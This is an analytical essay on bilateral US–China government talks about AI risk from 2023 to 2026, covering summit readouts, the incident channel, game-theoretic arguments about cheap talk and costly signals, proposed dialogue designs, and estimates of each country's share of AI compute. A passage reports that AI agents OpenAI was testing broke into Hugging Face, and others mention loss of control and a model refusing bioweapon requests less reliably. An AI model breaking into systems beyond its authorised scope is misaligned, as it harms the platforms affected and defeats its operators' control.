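# Whether bilateral US–China talks on AI risk are worth pursuing

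## The talks and the dispute over them

In US–China talks on AI risk, officials of the two governments discuss the harm that artificial intelligence could do and how to prevent it. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Delegations first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, after a long gap, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a line for warning each other of dangerous events. They have agreed on less than some headlines suggested, and their accounts of what they agreed differ. People in both capitals doubt that the talks are worthwhile.

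### What counts as an AI risk talk

The harms under discussion range from misuse, such as a criminal group using a model for cyberattacks, to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Military use falls somewhere between the two, since a commander may rely on an AI system's recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

Talks about these harms are official when the participants speak for their governments. Track II talks bring together experts who do not represent a government. These experts can be franker than officials, but they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

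Arms control is more demanding because it sets binding limits on what each side may build or deploy. It also usually relies on verification, which means checking, by technical or other means, that each party is keeping its promises. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced on AI goes that far. The incident channel of September 2026, an agreed line for one government to tell the other about a dangerous AI event, is better described as a confidence-building measure, which makes each side's conduct easier for the other to understand without setting binding limits. Talks can also lead to parallel action, where each side takes a safety step for its own reasons, without making it conditional on the other's.

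Trade bargaining is the hardest to keep separate from risk talks, because the two governments are also fighting over compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The United States restricts what China may buy, so a negotiator could offer chips in exchange for safety promises. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, urge the US government to refuse any such deal, as it did in 2024. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted after the May 2026 summit that trade negotiating teams were now coordinating the AI agenda, whereas the first round had been run more like diplomacy and scientific exchange. They saw a practical reason for the change, since the trade teams meet often and their channel has stayed open, but they expected it to make the new dialogue lean towards export controls.

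### The record from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva the following May. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

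The next agreement to talk came eighteen months later, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep nonstate actors from getting hold of AI models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the remark and treats the planned talks as a significant and neglected outcome of the summit. Open-weight models complicate Bessent's aim, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

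Beijing described the same outcome differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Washington had not yet published anything similar and that the Chinese announcement gave no time frame. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum convened by Stanford University's DigiChina project, was more impressed, and counted the start of institution-building on mutual vulnerabilities among the summit's profound achievements.

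Quartz (2026), relaying a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, wrote in July that Bessent would lead the talks for the United States. China had not yet decided which ministries to send, and it wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. That is close to a reversal of the Geneva talks, where the Americans had brought the technicians.

The meeting took place on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's briefing of 24 September, which the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, a description that excludes the Geneva talks. The round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an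 earlier trade arrangement, according to the English version of the briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On the last day of the visit, 25 September, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. China confirmed both the next day.

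Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as wanting the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, around a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

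It is unclear whether officials have held another round since. The website of Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave only the month of the session. News searches in English and Chinese up to 4 December found no report that it took place.

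Officials may have met despite that silence, since they can hold a working session without announcing it. If they did not, the governments missed the date in their September texts, unless they count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Washington at least could argue that it was, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi will see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

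### Two sets of texts

Each government normally publishes a readout, its own summary of a diplomatic meeting, and comparing the two shows how much they overlap. For September, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House fact sheet and the statement from China's State Council. For November, the comparison is less even because the American account comes from a television interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the interview most fully, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Xinhua's wording of what Xi told Trump.

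| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2026** | | |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **November 2026** | | |
| Form of the account | Bessent's interview | Written official account |
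| Human control | No "major military operation" without a human involved | AI should remain "under human control" |
| Limits on military systems | Yes, in general terms | None mentioned |

The September texts are nearly identical except in vocabulary. Since that month, the US government has called AI "super intelligence", as Trump wished. Researchers have long used the word more narrowly, for a machine far more capable than any human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes a November essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way, writing of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. An "SI incident" in the White House's sense could involve any AI system, not only one that capable.

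The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's text the next day kept "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* carried a Chinese spokesperson's statement that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording the United States had chosen, which was a polite way of not adopting it. The word itself matters little, but the episode is a reason to treat one government's announcement of a joint agreement as that government's version until the other confirms it.

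Neither government has explained what kind of event would lead it to use the channel or, as Berkowitz noted, what it would then tell the other. Some American commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which makes it sound more substantial than the published wording does.

Chinese negotiators seem well aware of the problem. One told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sketches what those specifics might be. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. The account also called for more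 countries to have a voice. If the November round did take place, this list is a fair guide to what the Chinese side hoped to discuss, though an outlet close to the state has reasons to present Beijing as the party with a plan.

The US and Chinese accounts from November differ in substance. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the ministry named no limits on military systems. Nothing in the Chinese text indicates that the presidents had discussed weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since a general commitment to human control could cover armed forces, but China has not said publicly that it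 does.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, so Bessent's interview is the main public evidence for it. His wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but might be allowed under the last.

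Bessent also did not say how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz asked whether an officer could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is also much less precise.

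It is also odd that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the agreement, since the two militaries have their own channels. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November, and another on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the groups' purpose as preventing miscalculation and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Bessent leads for Washington on China policy generally, so his announcing the agreement does not mean it is false. But defence officials would eventually have to write any working rule on military AI, and none has publicly taken on that task.

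### The case for talking, and who doubts it

The case for talking is that an AI accident or attack that begins in one country can hurt the other, and a government that knows whom to call is more likely to find out what happened before it guesses wrong. Former US officials have also made a more self-interested argument that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The talks can give Beijing the same insight into the United States.

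Critics have five main objections.

- The results may be symbolic, a named dialogue and a phrase about human control that oblige no company or army to change anything.
- Officials who explain how they test models, or what went wrong in an accident, may leak information that helps a rival attack or catch up.
- One side may trust a pledge that it cannot check and lower its guard while the other side carries on as before.
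- Talks between equals may confer legitimacy on Beijing as joint manager of world affairs, an arrangement often called the G2, in which the United States and China settle major world questions between themselves.
- Excluded states would suffer from an AI disaster too, and may see no reason to follow rules that two governments wrote without them.

The most prominent doubter in Washington is President Trump, who agreed to the talks. Before the September summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same view, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Al Bayan reported that after the summit he told reporters China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. In the same remarks, he called the conversation about AI lengthy, then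 said that he and Xi had not spent much time on it. In Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", yet that same week he told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His position is hard to determine from these statements, presumably for Chinese officials as well.

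Bessent promotes the dialogue but is wary of it. He has warned both countries against illusions about their differences, and he told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts consider a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable, but they do not reject talks as such, and they point out that China has begun to invest more in AI safety since the Geneva meeting. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents between the two armed forces, amid differing views within the US administration.

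China's public doubts about the talks come mostly from state media, commentators and advisers, while Xi himself speaks of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Asia Times (2026) summarised the suspicion in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, notably after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and that it would keep tightening its controls whatever the talks produced. The November chip restrictions probably did little to change that expectation. Trump believes that China wants to use AI safety to slow the United States down, while Chinese commentators expect the United States to keep holding China back during the talks. They cannot both be wholly right about who is ahead, but these suspicions make it harder for either side to take the other's safety proposals at face value.

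Some Chinese experts treat the speed of AI development and its safety as separate questions. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, rejected the appeals for a slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US AI companies, had published on 30 November. He argued that development mattered most and that regulators should focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, distrusted appeals from powerful figures with interests at stake. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese experts nonetheless favoured working with the United States on safety risks. Gong's model was civil aviation, with its safety standards and compulsory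 incident reporting. Neither government has yet promised the other such reporting on AI.

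## Deciding what the talks are for

Critics who call the talks symbolic can cite plenty of evidence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase that would fit almost any meeting. Neither government has published a 2026 commitment that would require a company to delay a model. Just before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks at best, in *AI Safety* (2026), a set of forecasts from the Center for European Policy Analysis. The governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which is close to what the forecasters expected.

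The critics describe the results accurately, but their objection also assumes that talk without commitment changes nothing, which is harder to defend. Commitments can also prove ineffective. Elly Rostoum, one of the forecasters, recalls that the two countries agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and she thinks whatever force the deal had is now mostly gone. Talk that binds nobody could still affect governments' actions in at least four ways.

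### What officials can achieve by talking

The simplest purpose of the talks is to share technical practice. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares testing AI models to crash-testing cars and points out that neither country has standard tests for the most extreme risks. Officials from either country could explain how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The other side could use that advice at once, without promising anything in return.

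Washington has reason to help a rival in this way because most Chinese models are open-weight, so a weak safeguard in China can also put Americans at risk. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than US models did. It also cites a Cold War precedent, when American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection techniques for arms control. China would have something to contribute too, since Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Singer reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

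Talking can also keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Had they broken into a Chinese bank instead, its defenders would have seen an intrusion from American systems and had to guess who ordered it. A quick message from Washington could have told them it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But a real attacker would send the same message, so the warning would need details that Chinese engineers could check against their own records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

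A third use is to prompt parallel action. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, favours discussions in which each side explains its fears and what it is doing about them, then acts on its own judgement. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings commentary. Biden and Xi each had their own reasons for wanting humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

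If both governments would have kept humans in control anyway, however, the talks in this example added little beyond the announcement. Talks contribute more to parallel action when one side learns that a danger is greater, or a precaution more practical, than it had thought. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, believes that Washington could influence China considerably by honestly showing what American developers have observed. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes her and proposes opening the dialogue with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

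Finally, a dialogue can give officials political cover to work on safety. On 8 September, Bessent dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An official in Beijing can say the same about the Americans. Officials in either government who want longer testing need an answer to this argument, and it helps if they can cite what the other government has said about its own restrictions. This is mostly an inference about how bureaucracies work. A dialogue can also give cover to officials who would rather do nothing, since they can point to it as proof that they are acting.

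### When words can change a decision

A simple game helps show when talk could matter. Suppose each government must choose between racing and care, which means testing thoroughly and delaying a model that fails. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
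| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both are careful, but a government that is careful alone does worst of all. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's estimate, that China will be careful. The expected payoffs are:

- Care: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Care is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 2/3. If Washington puts the chance at 60 per cent, racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 against 2.4. At 70 per cent, care does, 2.8 against 2.7. The same sums apply to Beijing. Two governments that would both prefer mutual care can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will take care. A conversation that raises their confidence a little could change what they do.

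If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Care would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain that its rival would be careful would race, to get 5 instead of 4. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the other side's intentions cannot solve it.

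Much of the disagreement about the talks is over which game the two countries are playing. Someone who thinks AI leadership brings lasting military and economic dominance will put the prize for racing alone near 5. The Center for American Progress argues that an uncontrollable AI system could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule, which would make the prize worth much less to Beijing.

Even in the friendlier game, the United States would learn little from a Chinese promise to be careful, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann identified in 1990. China wants the United States to be careful whatever China itself plans to do. If China races, it gets 3 when the United States is careful and 2 when the United States races. If China is careful, it gets 4 and 0 respectively. It therefore has a reason to promise care either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's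 conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that bind nobody and don't themselves affect the payoffs.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that cheap talk would help anyway, and there is experimental support for both views. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that players who could not communicate drifted towards the worse of two stable outcomes, while non-binding messages moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their opponent, as both governments do in the game above. Aumann's problem would disappear if racing alone were worse for a government than racing together, because a government that meant to race would then not want its rival to be careful, but it is hard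 to imagine an AI race like that.

The usual reply to Aumann is that governments can back their words with actions that a deceiver would be unwilling to take. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that such costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure his opponents at the end of the Cold War, and developed his account of trust in a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

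In the game, a sacrifice is a convincing signal only if a sincere government would find it worthwhile and a deceiver would not. Suppose both governments will race, scoring 2 points each, unless one wins the other's trust. Being trusted gains 2 points for a government that sincerely prefers mutual care, which it values at 4, and 3 points for a deceiver that values racing alone at 5. If a gesture would lose either of them only 1 point, both will make it, so it doesn't reveal which is sincere. It is convincing if the sincere government would lose less than 2 points by making it and the deceiver would lose more than 3. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of these effects. That is encouraging, but it does not establish how large a sacrifice two rival governments would need to make.

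For AI, a costly signal might be an outside audit of a country's own developers or a delay to one of its own models. The Center for American Progress notes that the US government has already kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps burdened American companies, but they are poor signals to Beijing because the government has not published the framework it uses, and the order to Anthropic restricted foreign access, which China could easily see as another technology control. Chinese companies also have room to do more. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year.

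Talks can also change the payoffs themselves, an advantage that the debate over promises tends to hide. Suppose they lead to better testing methods that make it easier to be careful, so that a government that is careful alone gets 1 instead of 0. In the friendlier game, the confidence it needs that its rival will also be careful falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the rival has promised nothing. In the harsher game, this improvement is not enough to make care worthwhile.

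New evidence of danger could matter even more. If officials conclude that racing carries an expected loss of more than 2 points for their own country, whatever the other country does, care becomes the better choice in both games at every value of *p*. Parallel action on this basis requires no trust in the other government. Whether a dialogue can persuade officials of such a danger is an empirical question, but Aumann's objection does not apply to evidence they can check. The two governments therefore have more to gain from sharing methods and evidence than from collecting assurances.

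### Rival designs for the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander want roughly that. They propose a regular exchange between government experts, with no negotiation and no concessions, on a short list of risks:

- cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- failures such as defective code or mistaken advice that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-weight models. MacCarthy's earlier article, *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, suggested starting with no expectation of any agreement. The AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer likewise propose that the two sides work on a shared understanding of risk and on best practices for reducing it.

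This design requires little of the other side beyond sending people who know the subject and letting them speak. Even that was difficult in Geneva, and it could be again. The Brookings commentary mentions a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, which would have given the meeting authority but made it more political. In the end, Bessent and He Lifeng met as trade negotiators. An exchange can also fail less visibly, if experts meet for years and learn from each other but no company changes a release decision.

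Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis management mechanism with red lines, meaning acts that each side tells the other it will not tolerate. The red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. For this to work, each government must be candid about what alarms it, and Triolo adds that both must bring expertise in cyber operations, intelligence and laboratory work. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for the next phase and would wait to set red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

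The list mixes different kinds of problems. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain a bioweapon, but model theft is a complaint by one competitor about another. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. If distillation becomes a red line, Beijing will have good reason to think the talks are partly meant to slow China down. And if a red line is vague, each side could deny having crossed it.

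Chris McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI in Biden's National Security Council, has the more demanding goal of eventually reaching agreements that constrain both countries' AI, although he expects the constraints on American capabilities to be modest. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he doubts that Beijing would make or keep such an agreement now. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that it believes it can catch up. He would therefore limit the dialogue strictly to safety while tightening export controls until the American lead reached 18 or 24 months. At that point, he argues, China would fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides.

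McGuire argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. Nine months later, in 1963, they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China has never had such a crisis, and its military strategists have argued that arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall opinion article, includes an anecdote in which its American author mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

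If that is how Chinese officials think, McGuire is right to expect resistance, but pressure may also strengthen that resistance. His plan needs both countries to accept limits when China is weak and the United States is strong. An American government with a two-year lead would have less reason to restrain its own laboratories than it has today. China could also respond by relying less on American technology. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

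In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discuss a pacing deal, under which both countries would slow the development of frontier AI. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. In a 2025 article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they had already called international collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

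Unlike reassurance, a trade penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into the friendlier game. If a country that races alone loses 2 points in trade, for example, its payoff falls from 5 to 3. But this works only if China believes the threat, both sides can detect cheating, and Washington slows down too. Bessent's comments in September make the last condition doubtful. The threat would also hurt American businesses and strain the trade relationship through which the two governments now run their AI dialogue. Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

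The Center for American Progress would explore pacing without the threat. Before the September round, it proposed an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents. The incident channel roughly matches the first proposal. Of the others, publishing safety research is the most interesting because it could help even if only one side did it. For example, Chinese developers might build American control methods into open-weight models used around the world.

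### What the two governments say they want

In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI and for closer communication and coordination on its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is broad enough to fit any of the designs. A commentary from China's state broadcaster before the September talks was more specific. It said Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and should first prove that its rules work equally well against its own companies. The second condition is a request for Washington to show good faith by constraining its own companies, though it also sounds like a debating point.

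Chinese scholars have described wider aims. Sun and Zhang (2024), of Tsinghua University, wrote in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* that a dialogue could reduce AI's risks, steady US–China relations and reassure other countries. They wanted officials to discuss misuse by non-state actors and loss of control, but also unemployment, military AI and ways to use AI against climate change and drug trafficking. They saw a contradiction in Washington wanting to talk about safety while restricting Chinese technology. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep safety talks separate from technology restrictions, and McGuire wants to pursue both at once, so this objection is a problem for nearly every American proposal.

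Bessent's stated aims are closest to an exchange of practice. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, besides testing methods and the incident channel, he expected the two sides to share best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Beijing's conditions do not rule out any of this. A technical exchange and a working incident channel are therefore the most realistic purposes for now, and they would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on limits.

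But either government could hold the talks for show. James Lewis, another of the Center for European Policy Analysis forecasters, thinks Xi wants to reassert China's status as America's peer and win concessions while giving up very little. Trump also benefits from friendly summits, and an AI dialogue gives both leaders something to announce when trade negotiators have little to offer. Such a dialogue could lead officials to think someone is managing the risk when nobody has defined an incident or assigned staff to the channel.

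Talks would be worse if one side were using them to gain time. McGuire suspects that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to obtain technology it needs to catch up. Thorbecke reports the opposite fear in China, that Washington will use safety as another tool of containment. In November, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met, which counts against the simplest version of the American suspicion. If Beijing hoped the dialogue would hold off those controls, it did not succeed. China objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. It is less clear whether the experts' exchange also survived, because there is no public report that the November session took place.

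## Checking whether two countries are enough

The rival designs for the dialogue all assume that Washington and Beijing are the right two governments to hold it. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), published just before the May summit, gives the usual reason, which is that the two countries have 90 per cent of all frontier compute and are therefore "the only ones with real regulatory clout". Four days later, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also wrote that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to move the rest of the world towards effective AI governance, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

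Spelled out, this duopoly argument has four premises:

1. The United States and China hold nearly all frontier capability.
2. The gravest risks come from frontier AI.
3. Neither country will restrain its developers while it fears the other.
4. Other countries will follow what the two agree, or the two can bring them along.

People who make the argument often treat two claims as one. The first is that the two countries are necessary, so no arrangement can work if either stays out. The second is that they are sufficient, so an arrangement between them would work whatever everyone else did. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

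### Where the 90 per cent comes from

The Economist named no source for its figure. The most likely source is Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which estimates the share of AI supercomputer performance hosted in each country in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, gives similar shares for May 2025, about three-quarters for the United States and 15 per cent for China. By February 2026, *The AI Weekly*, a newsletter from the bank MUFG, was giving 75 and 15 per cent, which add up to 90, as shares of "global frontier AI compute" and crediting Epoch and the Federal Reserve. If The Economist's figure came from these estimates, it was about a year old when it appeared.

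Pilz and colleagues could count only the supercomputers they knew about, and they were unsure whether China's apparent share of 40 per cent at the start of 2022 was real or a result of limited data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of the country's computing infrastructure.

Epoch AI has since tried other methods. It used customs records to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022, a result listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips.

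| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | About 75% | About 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Chips since 2022 by destination, published October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70%, held by five companies | Just over 5%, held by all Chinese companies | 14 to 1 |

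On the customs estimate, the two countries have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute. The estimates' methods differ too much to prove that the joint share has fallen, but the other 18 per cent is nearly twice what China has. Some of it is probably under American control, since a data centre's location doesn't reliably show who owns it. The largest project in Epoch's 2025 list of planned sites is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with several American companies. The list also includes a three-gigawatt site in South Korea and sites of a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, France and India.

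The ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute.) The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Adding that many would raise China's share from about 5 per cent to about 8, and even the top of the range would raise it only to about 13.

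On any of these estimates, the United States and China are not equals. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the compute of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

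Washington could narrow the gap by allowing chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of these chips so far, so Beijing's push for self-reliance is helping to keep the gap wide.

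### How far behind Chinese models are

Measured by capability, only the United States is at the frontier. Since 2023, American organisations have developed every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

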